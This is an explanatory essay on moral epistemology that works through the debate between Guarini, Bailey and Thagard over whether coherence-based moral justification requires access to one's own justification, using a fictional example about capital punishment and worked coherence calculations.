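# Whether moral justification requires knowing that one's justification is sound

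## What it means for a moral belief to be justified

Moral epistemology is the philosophical study of how people can know, or reasonably believe, that an action or practice is right or wrong. Much of it concerns justification. A justified belief is one that a person holds on good enough grounds, unlike a guess or a prejudice. Philosophers disagree about what counts as good enough grounds in ethics, and about whether the person has to be able to tell that her grounds are good enough. The *access requirement* is the claim that a belief is justified only if the believer can know, or justifiably believe, that it is justified.

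The requirement matters most for views that tie justification to how well a person's beliefs fit together, because those beliefs might fit together very well without the person being able to tell. Marcello Guarini (2003) raised this difficulty against a computer model of ethical reasoning in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, and Andrew Bailey (2003) replied in *Commentary on Guarini*. The debate's terms are easy to confuse, so it helps to apply them to one person.

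Irene believes that capital punishment is wrong. She also believes that killing a defenceless person is wrong, that the death penalty does not deter murderers, and that preventing serious crime is good. But when she thinks about Paul Bernardo, whom a Canadian court convicted of the prolonged sexual torture and murder of two young women, she feels that he deserved execution. Irene is fictional, but according to Guarini, some people who had long argued against capital punishment felt the same about Bernardo.

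### Being right, being justified and showing it

Irene's belief is true if capital punishment is wrong, but whether she is justified in holding it depends on her grounds. She might have reached a true belief by tossing a coin, or a false one by carefully weighing good evidence. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) note in *Reflective Equilibrium* that most epistemologists accept that some justified beliefs are false and some true beliefs are unjustified.

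Justification is still related to truth. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, William Alston holds that to call a belief justified is to rate it highly relative to the aim of having many true beliefs and few false ones. So the fact that opposing the death penalty keeps the peace at family dinners does not make Irene's belief more justified. Justification in this sense also comes in degrees, since her evidence can be stronger or weaker.

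A person can have good grounds for a belief without basing the belief on them. Suppose Irene has read and understood the research on deterrence, but opposes the death penalty only because her favorite singer does. Clayton Littlejohn uses the standard terms for this distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Irene has *propositional* justification because there are good grounds for her to believe what she does, but she lacks *doxastic* justification because she does not base her belief on those grounds.

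Being justified is a state that Irene is in, while showing that her belief is justified is something she does. Alston complains that philosophers often confuse the two. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has never defended the belief. Irene, likewise, may be justified without ever having argued about executions with anyone. If she does argue, say with her brother, she can try to show him either that capital punishment is wrong or that her belief is justified. The first argument is about executions and the second is about her grounds, though people move between the two in real conversation.

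Being justified in a belief is different from being able to persuade others of it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point to Galileo, who was justified in believing that there are mountains on the moon but could not justify it to his contemporary Cremonini, who refused to look through the telescope. They also imagine a cult leader whose arguments win over her followers but do not make anyone justified in believing that they should live as she teaches.

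### Foundationalism and coherentism

If Irene's brother asks why capital punishment is wrong, she may answer that it kills a defenceless person. He can then ask why that is wrong, and so on. Her answers might continue forever, end with something that needs no further support, or lead back to something she has already said.

Foundationalists hold that chains of justification end in *basic* beliefs, which are justified but not by other beliefs. The rest of what a person justifiably believes depends on them. In ethics, the candidates include principles that strike people as self-evident. Some philosophers add beliefs formed through moral perception, holding that a person can simply see that an act is wrong. Irene's belief that killing the defenceless is wrong might be basic, and her view of capital punishment would then be an application of it.

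Coherentists hold that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of beliefs rather than to chains of them, and that a system is justified because its members support one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* lists the usual comparisons, to webs, rafts and the bricks of an arch, and reports that coherentism is a minority position among epistemologists but widely accepted in ethics. A single belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system, and arguably only if it adds to the coherence. Irene's feeling about Bernardo does not fit her other beliefs.

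On the strongest version of coherentism, coherence is both necessary and sufficient for justification. Weak foundationalists take an intermediate position. They say that each of Irene's convictions must start with some credibility of its own, perhaps very little, which coherence can then increase. Kauppinen and Hirvelä prefer a version of this view.

Coherence requires more than the absence of contradiction. Irene's belief that executions are wrong is consistent with her belief that tomorrow is Wednesday, but neither supports the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists the criteria used by Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist of the 1980s. A system of beliefs must be logically consistent. It is more coherent if its members have many strong inferential connections, and less coherent if it divides into unconnected groups, contains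 unexplained anomalies or is improbable by its own standards.

These criteria apply to a whole system, so they concern global rather than local coherence. *Local coherence* is the fit between two elements. Irene's opposition to capital punishment fits locally with her principle about the defenceless but clashes with her verdict on Bernardo. *Global coherence* is the fit of a whole set of accepted and rejected elements. Irene could keep her opposition and drop the verdict on Bernardo. Or she could keep the verdict and conclude that capital punishment is sometimes justified, which would mean qualifying her principle as well. Each option gives a candidate system with its own global coherence, and calling a moral view more coherent than its rivals means comparing such systems.

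### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers usually describe reaching a coherent view as a search for reflective equilibrium. The idea comes from logic. Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that people justify rules of inference by checking them against the particular inferences they accept, and vice versa. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman granted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

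John Rawls brought the procedure into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from *considered judgments*, which a person makes without hesitation when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Irene's verdict on Bernardo does not yet count if she formed it in a rage straight after reading about the trial, but it does if she still holds it with confidence a month later, when she is calm. Rawls treated the firmest considered judgments, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points that principles ought to match, though even these can be revised.

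Then come the principles. Irene might try the principle that the state may never kill someone who no longer threatens anybody. It explains her opposition to the death penalty, and it also rules out executing Bernardo. She can revise the principle, perhaps by making an exception for the very worst crimes, or she can give up the verdict. She goes back and forth like this until her principles and her judgments agree. (Rawls's own procedure has an extra step. He imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents or social position, and he adjusts the conditions of that choice as well.)

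Irene's equilibrium is *narrow* if she only makes the opinions she began with coherent, and *wide* if she has also considered rival principles and the arguments for and against them. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (2010, first published in 1979), Norman Daniels starts from the common picture of a moral theory as having two tiers, a set of judgments and the principles that account for them. Daniels adds a third tier of background theories. For Irene, these might include an account of what punishment is for and criminologists' findings about deterrence.

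The background theories must provide some support of their own. If Irene accepts a theory of punishment only because it condemns executions, the theory cannot support her principle beyond what her judgment about executions already does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* discusses this requirement as the independence constraint.

The method is informal. Kauppinen and Hirvelä identify eight choices that anyone specifying it has to make, such as whether the starting judgments need credibility of their own, and calculate that these generate 256 versions. The ordinary versions give Irene no formula for weighing an attractive principle against a verdict she finds hard to give up. Reaching equilibrium does not automatically settle whether she is justified, either. T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that one can grant that a person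 searched conscientiously without granting that she is justified in accepting the principles she arrived at. Whether the principles themselves are justified is a separate question.

Rawls called this equilibrium "reflective" because people in it know which principles their judgments conform to and what those principles derive from. Kauppinen and Hirvelä also include knowledge in their definition, on which Irene is in reflective equilibrium if her beliefs cohere and she knows that they do. They add that if coherence depends on how her beliefs actually support one another, she can wrongly think she has reached it. By this definition, someone whose beliefs cohere perfectly but who has never noticed is not in reflective equilibrium, but the definition leaves open whether she is any less justified.

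### Four things one might demand

*Internalism* about justification is the view that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, for example by reflection or introspection. (Some internalists say instead that justification depends only on the believer's mental life.) *Externalism* denies this. For an externalist, Irene's belief can be justified partly by the fact that she formed it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, even if she has no way of detecting that fact. Alvin Goldman, in *What Is Justified Belief?*, assumes that some process or property makes a belief justified, but leaves open whether the believer knows that it is justified or could give a justification for it.

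Internalists differ over how much must be accessible. Many ask only for access to the grounds of a belief. Others, as Littlejohn explains, hold that a person also has access to whether those grounds are adequate. Irene can list her reasons for opposing the death penalty, so she has access to her grounds. It is harder to tell whether they add up to a better system than the one that makes an exception for Bernardo. Coherentism itself takes no side, because it requires justified beliefs to belong to a coherent system without specifying whether the believer must be able to see the coherence.

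Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, arranges such questions in levels. At the bottom is a plain claim, such as that capital punishment is wrong. One level up, Irene is justified in believing it. On the level above that, she is justified in believing that she is justified, and the series can go on. A parallel series runs from knowing something to knowing that one knows it. If justification comes from coherence, there are four things one might demand of Irene, each on top of the ones before:

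1. Her view is more coherent than its rivals.
2. She could find out that it is.
3. She justifiably believes that it is.
4. She knows that it is.

Suppose that the system opposing all executions is the most coherent one open to Irene, but that the comparison involves so many beliefs that she cannot make it. Then she meets only the first demand. If she had a free month, paper and a method she could follow, she would also meet the second, even if she never made the comparison. (Whether she "could" make it depends largely on what help is allowed, since a computer might let her do what she could not do from memory.) To meet the third, she must believe that this system is the most coherent and have good grounds for that belief. She might have made the comparison herself, or a careful friend might have made it and told her the result.

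The fourth demand is stricter still. If the friend made two mistakes in the working that happened to cancel out, Irene would have a justified and true belief that her view is the more coherent, but most philosophers would deny that she knows it, because she is right by luck.

Because the demands are about coherence and the access requirement is about justification, a person who meets the demands must also believe that coherence justifies beliefs in order to meet the access requirement. Irene might know that her view is the most coherent one available but have no opinion on whether coherence justifies anything.

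The dispute is over which of the four demands Irene must meet to be justified, and which she must meet only when she wants to convince her brother that her view is better than his. In that argument, one of her premises would be "my view is more coherent than yours", and she would need a reason for it. Guarini calls the ability to use the ranking in this way *argumentative access*. One could hold that being justified requires meeting only the first demand, while arguing from coherence requires meeting the third. One could also hold that a person who cannot make the argument is not justified.

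### Two senses of "sound"

On one reading, Irene's justification is sound if her view is as coherent as it seems. Suppose she opposes executions because she thinks the state must never kill the defenceless, but she also approves of air strikes on sleeping soldiers. If she has never compared these two positions, her views will seem to her more coherent than they are.

It can also mean asking whether coherence of that kind is a good guide to truth. Irene's beliefs might fit together as well as she thinks and still be false. Most modern coherentists offer coherence as a theory of justification, not of truth, so they need a separate account of how the two are linked. The four demands concern only the first sense. Irene could meet all of them, and know that her view is more coherent than every rival, without knowing whether that makes it more likely to be true.

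## The dispute over Thagard's model of moral reasoning

In the 1990s, Paul Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, set out to turn the loose idea of beliefs fitting together into a calculation. Someone could in principle use it to work out whether Irene's view of capital punishment is more coherent than her brother's. Guarini objected that Irene could not work this out herself, and Bailey replied that she might not need to.

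### Coherence as a sum

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, define coherence for any finite set of *elements*, which in ethics are mostly propositions. *Constraints* link some pairs of elements. A constraint is positive if the two elements fit together, for instance because one entails or explains the other, and negative if they conflict, for instance because they contradict each other. Each constraint has a weight, a number that represents its strength.

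Solving a coherence problem means dividing the elements into a set A that one accepts and a set R that one rejects. A division satisfies a positive constraint if both elements are in A or both are in R. It satisfies a negative constraint if one element is in A and the other is in R. The coherence of the division is

W = the sum of the weights of the constraints it satisfies

and the most coherent division is one whose W no other division exceeds. The weights describe local coherence, while W measures global coherence.

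Irene's problem makes a small example, with invented numbers and one change to her story: she has now come across some evidence that executions deter murderers. The elements are:

- S, a fixed starting point that she always accepts
- K, "killing a defenceless person is wrong"
- C, "capital punishment is wrong"
- B, "Bernardo should be executed"
- D, "execution deters"

S gives some propositions initial credibility. The weight of the link between S and K represents how credible K seems to Irene before she considers how it fits with anything else. In the table below, the S–K link has a weight of 3 and the S–B link has a weight of 1, so she trusts her principle more than her feeling about Bernardo.

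| Constraint | Weight | Oppose all executions (accept K, C, D; reject B) | Execute Bernardo (accept B, D; reject K, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–K, positive | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S–B, positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| K–C, positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D–B, positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S–D, positive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C–B, negative | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| W | 15 | 13 | 12 |

Since S is fixed, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to accept or reject the other four propositions. Opposing all executions while granting that they deter has the highest score. Irene's old view, which opposes all executions and denies that they deter, scores 12. Accepting all four propositions scores 11, because it violates the constraint between C and B.

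The result depends on the weights. If Irene's feeling about Bernardo were stronger, so that S–B weighed 3 instead of 1, executing him would win by 14 to 13. At a weight of 2, the two views would tie.

S is needed to break a tie. Without it, accepting K and C while rejecting B and D would score 9, and so would the reverse, because swapping all the acceptances and rejections leaves the same constraints satisfied. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, found the same symmetry when analyzing six propositions from the 2025 Oval Office argument between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The calculation separated the propositions into two groups of three but could not determine which group to accept. Huntsman accepted the group containing the statement that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014, because that was an established fact.

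Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem *discriminating* if it favors certain elements without guaranteeing that they end up accepted. In science the favored elements are observations and experimental results, which are partly caused by the world. Irene's S favors a moral principle and a feeling about a murderer, and what makes these trustworthy is much less clear. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that this difficulty is more serious in ethics than in science.

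Another limitation is that each constraint links only two elements. The propositions "killing a defenceless person is always wrong", "Bernardo is defenceless" and "executing Bernardo is not wrong" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true together. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their definition does not handle such cases.

Irene could work out her 16 scores on the back of an envelope, but every additional proposition doubles the number of divisions, and with 100 propositions there are more than 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so they rely on methods of approximation. Their main one is a simple neural network with a unit for each proposition. Each unit has an activation between −1 and 1. On every cycle, the program adds up the input that unit j receives from the units linked to it,

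net_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i

and then updates the unit's own activation:

new a_j = a_j(1 − d) + net_j(1 − a_j) if net_j is positive
new a_j = a_j(1 − d) + net_j(a_j + 1) otherwise

Here w_ij is the weight of the link, negative if the constraint is negative, and d is a small decay rate such as 0.05. When the activations stop changing, the propositions above a threshold such as zero count as accepted. The network is not guaranteed to find the highest W, or even to settle. But Thagard and Verbeurgt report that in more than a dozen applications to scientific and legal disputes, some with over 150 propositions, their program always settled in fewer than 200 cycles.

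They also propose dividing the W of a division by the W of the best division. For Irene, executing Bernardo would then score 12/13, or about 0.92. But the best W is generally unknown in a large problem, so someone who had calculated the W of her own view would still not know how close it was to the best one. The alternative is to divide by the total weight of all the constraints, which she can always add up. Opposing all executions then scores only 13/15, or about 0.87, although no other division does better.

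### Four kinds of coherence

Thagard (1998), in *Ethical coherence*, applies the method to moral reasoning, which he takes to combine four kinds of coherence.

*Deductive* coherence is the fit between general principles and particular judgments. In Irene's network it is the link between K and C. (Strictly, K entails C only with the further premise that capital punishment kills defenceless people. Thagard leaves such premises out of his diagrams.)

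*Explanatory* coherence is the fit between hypotheses and evidence. Thagard (1989) first developed an account of it to model how scientists choose between theories. Explanatory coherence matters in ethics because some moral principles depend on facts, such as whether executions deter crime.

*Deliberative* coherence is the fit between actions and goals. An action coheres with a goal that it helps to achieve, so if execution deters murder, executing Bernardo coheres with the goal of preventing murders. Goals that a person has for their own sake get some priority, as evidence does, but she can still end up abandoning them.

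*Analogical* coherence is the fit between judgments about similar cases. Guarini's example is Judith Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. Thomson imagines that someone kidnaps you and connects you to a stranger who will die if you disconnect yourself. She argues that if you are allowed to disconnect yourself, a woman is allowed to end some pregnancies, because the cases are alike.

Thagard's own example is the case of Paul Bernardo. As Guarini reproduces it, the network contains nine propositions and goals besides the evidence, including "low prison expenses" and "capital punishment is sometimes justified". These nine can be divided into accepted and rejected in 512 ways. One algorithm runs on the whole network, so evidence about deterrence can change the verdict on Bernardo, and that verdict can affect whether a principle is accepted.

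Thagard calls his models *biscriptive*, a word he coined for models that are both descriptive and prescriptive. A biscriptive model describes how people reason when they follow the best practices that their cognitive capacities allow. One can use it to criticize someone who reasons worse than she could.

He also claims that the theory avoids two problems with foundationalism. One is that nobody has found moral foundations that come close to winning general assent. The other is that the proposed foundations are too thin to support much of a moral view.

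### Guarini's argument

Guarini thinks the claim about foundationalism is premature, and his most important reason concerns access. His argument has five steps.

1. On Thagard's account, a person is justified in believing one set of beliefs rather than another if the first has more global coherence.
2. To argue for the first set on this basis, she needs a reason to accept the premise that it is the more coherent one.
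3. Unaided people cannot work out the coherence of any significant number of beliefs. Their conscious memory is too limited, and the average person cannot use the equations.
4. So people generally cannot argue for one set over another on the grounds of its coherence.
5. A theory of how people reason at their best has to guide them, and a ranking they cannot use in argument does not have enough prescriptive force to do that.

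The second step is hard to deny. The third is a claim about unaided people, and Guarini grants that a person might manage with a pencil and plenty of paper and time.

One reply Guarini considers is that a powerful computer could do the calculation for people. He answers that Thagard is trying to capture what people have historically regarded as good reasoning, and good reasoners of the past had no such computers. This answer works against a biscriptive theory, which is tied to human capacities, but not against someone who holds only that the most coherent view is the justified one. She can welcome a computer as a new way of finding out which view that is.

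The other reply is that the brain does the calculation unconsciously. Thagard's algorithm is a simplified neural network. Gilbert Harman (2011), a philosopher at Princeton, sees evidence that people reason by satisfying many constraints in parallel until they reach a reflective equilibrium. Harman distinguishes this internal reasoning, which tends to be unconscious, from the reasoning people do with one another. He adds that the principles involved in internal reasoning may not be the familiar ones people cite in discussion.

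Guarini answers that a neural net in the brain may well settle on the most coherent set of beliefs, but that this is not enough if the person has no argumentative access to the ranking of sets by coherence. Such a person holds the most coherent beliefs because they are the most coherent, and lacks only the ability to say so. To find fault with her, Guarini needs a further premise linking her inability to argue that her view is superior to some defect in the view or in her right to hold it.

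### Bailey's reply

Bailey identifies the missing premise as a kind of internalism about ethical knowledge. As Bailey puts it, Guarini's worry suggests that we cannot know that an ethical position is justified unless we know that we know it. Thagard could deny this and say that people who reason well by his model's standards are justified in their moral beliefs, even if they cannot themselves tell that they are.

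Bailey says only that Thagard might be able to give this reply, and he thinks Guarini's objection has "quite a lot of force". He does not try to show that internalism is false, but he does show that the argument cannot refute Thagard without assuming internalism. An externalist can accept the first four steps and still say that Irene is justified, because her beliefs have the property that justifies beliefs.

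But Guarini needs a weaker internalism than Bailey's formulation suggests. Knowing that one knows is a very demanding condition, and many internalists would not require it. Guarini requires only that Irene have a reason to accept that her view is the more coherent one, which is close to the third of the four demands on her, that she justifiably believe this. So rejecting the KK principle, that anyone who knows something also knows or can know that they know it, does not refute his argument.

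Guarini's revised version of the argument, published in 2007, is explicitly about *reflective* justification, the kind people seek when they consider arguments and counterarguments. He grants that "justification" may have other defensible senses. He also sets aside justification that a person gets by deferring to someone else, as Irene would if she took a careful friend's word that her view was the more coherent. Not everyone can defer, because someone eventually has to have the reasons.

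The revision also adds cases modeled on BonJour's, in which people are reliably clairvoyant but have no reason to think they are. A woman would be in a similar position if her brain had settled on the most coherent beliefs but she had no sign of it.

Guarini supports the claim about human abilities by writing out more of the reasoning about Bernardo. He gives three short arguments for execution and three against it. Together they contain twelve propositions, including the claims that capital punishment promotes a sense of security and that it always requires killing a defenceless person. Twelve propositions can be divided into accepted and rejected ones in 4,096 ways, and he regards even these arguments as only a beginning.

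Restricting the argument to reflective justification makes it harder to reject but narrower. If reflective justification requires being able to state one's reasons, then someone who cannot say why her view is better obviously lacks reflective justification for preferring it. But an externalist can agree and add that Irene is justified in another sense. Facts about memory and computation cannot settle which of these senses matters for moral beliefs.

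In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) gives a reason to care about the reflective sense. Suppose a machine adds a verdict on a disputed case to a large set of earlier verdicts, does the same with the opposite verdict, and reports only that the first set is more coherent. Guarini doubts that people would find this helpful, even if the machine also gave the scores. A machine that pointed out important similarities to an earlier case, and explained away the apparent differences, would be much more useful.

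This differs from the 2003 objection, which was that people could not get the ranking. Here they have it, but it helps them little. Guarini seems right about someone who wants to understand why a verdict is correct, but a ranking might still give a person some reason to believe the verdict. If a machine with a good record told Irene that her brother's view was more coherent than hers, and she thought that coherence justifies beliefs, she would have learned something relevant, though she would not yet know what was wrong with her own view.

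### If the argument is only about showing

Guarini could drop the claim about who is justified and argue only that people cannot *show* that their moral views are the more coherent ones. Bailey's reply would then not apply to his argument. Externalists also think that a person who wants to convince her brother needs a reason she can give him.

The narrower argument still damages Thagard's claim to have escaped the problems of foundationalism. The first of those problems was a lack of general assent, and winning assent requires showing people that a view is justified. If nobody can tell which moral view has the highest W, the fact that one does will not lead anyone to agree. Guarini can therefore make this point without assuming internalism.

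The narrower argument is a much weaker objection to the theory of justification. Irene can argue with her brother without mentioning coherence. She can tell him that executing a man means killing someone defenceless, and if he accepts this, his other beliefs may shift to fit it. According to Bailey, Thagard stresses that conscious moral reasoning is piecemeal. Guarini writes that Thagard's theory lacks force unless people can argue that one *set* of beliefs is superior, but he overlooks ordinary arguments like Irene's.

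By 2013 he gives such arguments a central role. He describes two lawyers who appeal to conflicting precedents. One of them might break the stalemate by showing that her reading fits better with a range of past decisions, but only if that range can be surveyed during the argument. Coherence plays some role here, but only a local one. Any past case might turn out to be relevant, but that does not mean every past case has to enter the calculation.

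To support this, he calculates that 100 cases yield about a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like a third", and that a truth table for all of them would need 2 to the power of 1,000,000 steps. A truth table is a poor measure of how hard it is to check their consistency, because the comparisons are consistent as long as they form no cycles, which a computer can check quickly. But a million comparisons are still far more than a person could consciously review.

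However, good local arguments do not always lead to the most coherent view. Suppose Irene's brother gives every constraint the weight it has in the table but starts from the view in the last column, which scores 12. If Irene persuades him only that killing a defenceless person is wrong, his score falls to 11, because he now accepts K while still rejecting C. Every other single change lowers his score too. To reach 13, he would have to accept K and C and give up B all at once. If coherence is what justifies moral beliefs, then he would be right to resist each of Irene's arguments taken singly, even though he does not hold the best view open to him. He can notice this only by comparing whole divisions, which Guarini says people cannot do in cases of realistic size.

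Guarini also appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", so that before telling people to reason in a certain way, one should check that they are able to. The principle counts against a theory that requires people to hold the most coherent beliefs if they cannot reach them. But people may be able to reach such beliefs without being able to verify that they have, just as a cricketer can run to where the ball will land without being able to calculate its path. If Thagard is right that brains approximate the best division well enough, then people can do what his theory requires, and their inability to check the result does not violate the principle.

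### Who sets the weights

A computer would not settle the disagreement between Irene and her brother if they weighted the constraints differently. He might agree with all her numbers except the weight of S–B, which he sets at 3. Each could then run the calculation correctly and prove that their own view was the most coherent.

Guarini raises two problems about weights. The first is that ethics has no stock of settled disputes comparable to the one modelers can use in science to check a program's settings. He says people largely agree about which theories should have won the great scientific disputes of the past, and he reports that Thagard's program for explanatory coherence, using the same settings throughout, chose the correct theory in every historical case its users tried. The second problem is that even if ethics had such a stock, different settings could produce the same verdicts on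 all the old cases and different verdicts on a new one.

For example, two people might both use the numbers in the table, except that one gives S–B a weight of 0.5 and the other gives it 1.5. Both find that Bernardo should not be executed. They then consider a second murderer whose crimes strike them as equally bad, but whose execution would deter more people, so the link corresponding to D–B has a weight of 2. The first person still gets a highest score of 13, against execution, while the second gets 13.5, in favor of it. They could not have learned from their agreement about Bernardo which weight was right.

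Settings that have no moral meaning can also change the result. Suppose the neural network runs on Irene's original problem with S held at 1, every other unit starting at 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.05. If each link is a tenth of its weight in the table, the network rejects B and finds the best division. If each link is a hundredth of its weight, the proportions between Irene's convictions are the same, but the decay is relatively stronger. B then settles at about 0.07, just above the threshold of zero, and the network accepts everything, for a W of 11.

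Guarini's second problem is how much weight to give each of the four kinds of coherence. Thagard himself points out that a devout Kantian may give empirical considerations no weight, while a utilitarian may count only these. Guarini adds that R. M. Hare would presumably have given analogies little or no weight, because they rely on intuitions about cases, and Hare refused to take those intuitions for granted.

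Bailey divides the difficulties differently. He says one is general and has little to do with ethics, since any finite set of solved problems, in science as well, is compatible with many different networks. The other is that setting the weights is itself an ethical judgment. Someone who decides how much consequences count relative to principles is relying on an allegiance to some ethical framework, and she cannot derive that choice from logic. She cannot derive it from coherence either, at least within the same network, because the weights must be set before anyone can calculate W. A larger network might include propositions about the proper weights, but its own constraints would need weights too.

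This is a more serious problem for Thagard than the one about access, because it does not depend on internalism. His theory is supposed to do without moral foundations, but it starts with moral convictions entered as numbers. A coherentist who agrees with weak foundationalists that some convictions have credibility of their own can accept this. It is harder to accept for someone who hopes the calculation will produce agreement between people who start with different convictions.

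The choice of which propositions to write down raises a similar difficulty. Guarini objects that one can split a moral principle into several narrower ones that each entail the same verdict, and so raise the verdict's coherence without adding real support for it. Bailey finds this objection uncharitable. He says that Thagard is comparing different ways of dividing one given set of propositions, and need not hold that larger sets are more coherent than smaller ones.

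That answers the complaint as Guarini put it, but splitting a proposition can also change the ranking within a given set. Bernardo murdered two women. If Irene replaces B with "Bernardo should be executed for the first murder" and "Bernardo should be executed for the second murder", and gives each the same links B had, executing him beats opposing all executions by 18 to 17, even though she has learned nothing new about him or about punishment. She could prevent the reversal by halving some of the weights, but then she would have to judge for herself what counts as a single consideration.

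Thagard replies to the problem of weights that the extreme Kantian and utilitarian positions clash with most people's moral judgments, and that actual ethical arguments draw on both kinds of concern. He admits that he has no algorithm for setting the weights, but hopes that "once discussion establishes a common set of constraints, coherence algorithms can yield consensus". Bailey also notes that Thagard sees ethical deliberation as inherently social, rather than as something that takes place inside a single mind.

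Deliberation might help with access, since a group can divide up a comparison too large for any one member, and Irene's brother can notice a clash in her beliefs that she has overlooked. It helps less with the weights. Guarini replies that Thagard has shown at most that both Kantian and utilitarian considerations deserve *some* weight, which leaves open how much. If discussion did bring everyone to the same numbers, it would have to do so through moral argument before any algorithm ran, so most of the work of producing consensus would already be done.

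Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, note that researchers had almost always built coherence networks by hand, and report promising results from using language models to reconstruct such networks from sentences in ordinary English. Modelers' own choices can be questionable. Thagard, for example, built a network for the decision facing the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. For technical reasons, he treated the propositions that the aircraft was an F-14 and that it was taking off as inconsistent, though they are plainly consistent. When Huntsman had ChatGPT 4 rate the same pairs of propositions, it rated these two as consistent.

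Huntsman has also applied the method to arguments with moral content, including the oral argument in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools. One language model extracted the main propositions from the transcript, and another rated how consistent they were with each other. A program then found the most coherent way to divide the propositions. It placed three statements by the losing lawyer, Paul Wilson, on the side of the families challenging segregation. One was that segregation harms Black children but the harm has no legal significance.

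Systems like this weaken the factual step in Guarini's argument, at least for people willing to use them, but they do not supply the weights that Irene and her brother disagree about. Huntsman instructs the model to rate how consistent two propositions are while ignoring whether either is true, and consistency is different from importance. A language model can report that Irene's principle clashes with her verdict on Bernardo, but the rating does not determine how much her feeling about him should count against the principle. Users can stipulate ethical guidelines as propositions for the program to accept, but this again requires them to make the moral judgment first. Huntsman thinks people must ultimately decide such matters for themselves.

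## Arguments over whether a justified believer must know the belief is justified

Bailey's reply to Guarini relies on a dispute about justification in general. Epistemologists disagree over whether a person can be justified in a belief without being able to tell that she is. Their best-known examples are non-moral ones about the whereabouts of the American president, a dog waiting for its walk and the height of a tree.

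### Norman the clairvoyant

The most famous argument for the access requirement is a story in Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), quoted at length in Hasan's *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism* (2011). Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but he has no other evidence about where the President is.

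An externalist who thinks reliability justifies beliefs seems committed to saying that Norman is justified. BonJour thinks he obviously is not. From Norman's own perspective, it is an accident that his belief is true, so he has no more right to it than to a hunch.

*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes the three other clairvoyants BonJour presents before Norman. Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere other than where she believes he is. Casper has tested his supposed power many times and never confirmed it. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody is clairvoyant. An externalist can deal with these three cases by adding that a belief is unjustified if the believer has good reasons to doubt it or its source. Norman has no such reasons, so the addition does not apply to him.

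BonJour also imagines that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour says that if Norman had to bet on one of his two beliefs, it would be rational to bet on the one about the Attorney General, even though Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable.

But Norman has no grounds, whereas Irene can list hers, even if she cannot tell whether they make her view the more coherent one. So one can agree with BonJour about Norman and conclude that a justified believer needs access to some grounds, but deny that she must be able to tell how good they are.

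Some philosophers resist even the weaker conclusion. Hauptli quotes Robert Fogelin, who points out that people can tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart, though most have never heard of proprioception, the sense of bodily position they rely on. Fogelin thinks their beliefs are neither irrational nor irresponsible. An internalist can answer that these people, unlike Norman, have a lifetime of finding their legs where they expected them. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues more generally that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require.

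### BonJour's demand for a metajustification

People aim to have true beliefs but usually cannot make their beliefs true directly, so they try to have justified ones instead. BonJour concludes that justification is valuable only as a means to truth, and that it is irresponsible to accept a belief without a good reason to think it true. A philosopher who proposes standards of justification must therefore give an argument that beliefs meeting those standards are likely to be true. BonJour calls this argument a *metajustification*.

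He makes the same demand of ordinary believers. Unless the argument is available to them, at least in principle, the fact that a belief meets the standards gives them no reason to hold it. Alvin Plantinga, in *BonJourian Coherentism*, sets out what a believer would have to be able to argue. Slightly simplified, it is:

1. This belief belongs to my system of beliefs, which has been coherent and stable over a long period.
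2. Any belief that belongs to such a system is likely to be true.
3. So this belief is likely to be true.

BonJour requires the system of beliefs to keep taking in beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptual beliefs do. He defends the second premise by arguing that if such a system stays coherent for long, the best explanation is that the world causes the spontaneous beliefs and that the system roughly matches the world. A demon might be feeding the believer a coherent illusion, but BonJour holds that we can know without empirical evidence that this is less likely.

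The two premises correspond to the two senses in which a justification can be sound. The first is that the person's beliefs are as coherent as they seem, and the second is that such coherence is a guide to truth. BonJour requires the believer to be able to defend both. This is demanding, since few people have ever wondered whether a demon could keep their beliefs coherent.

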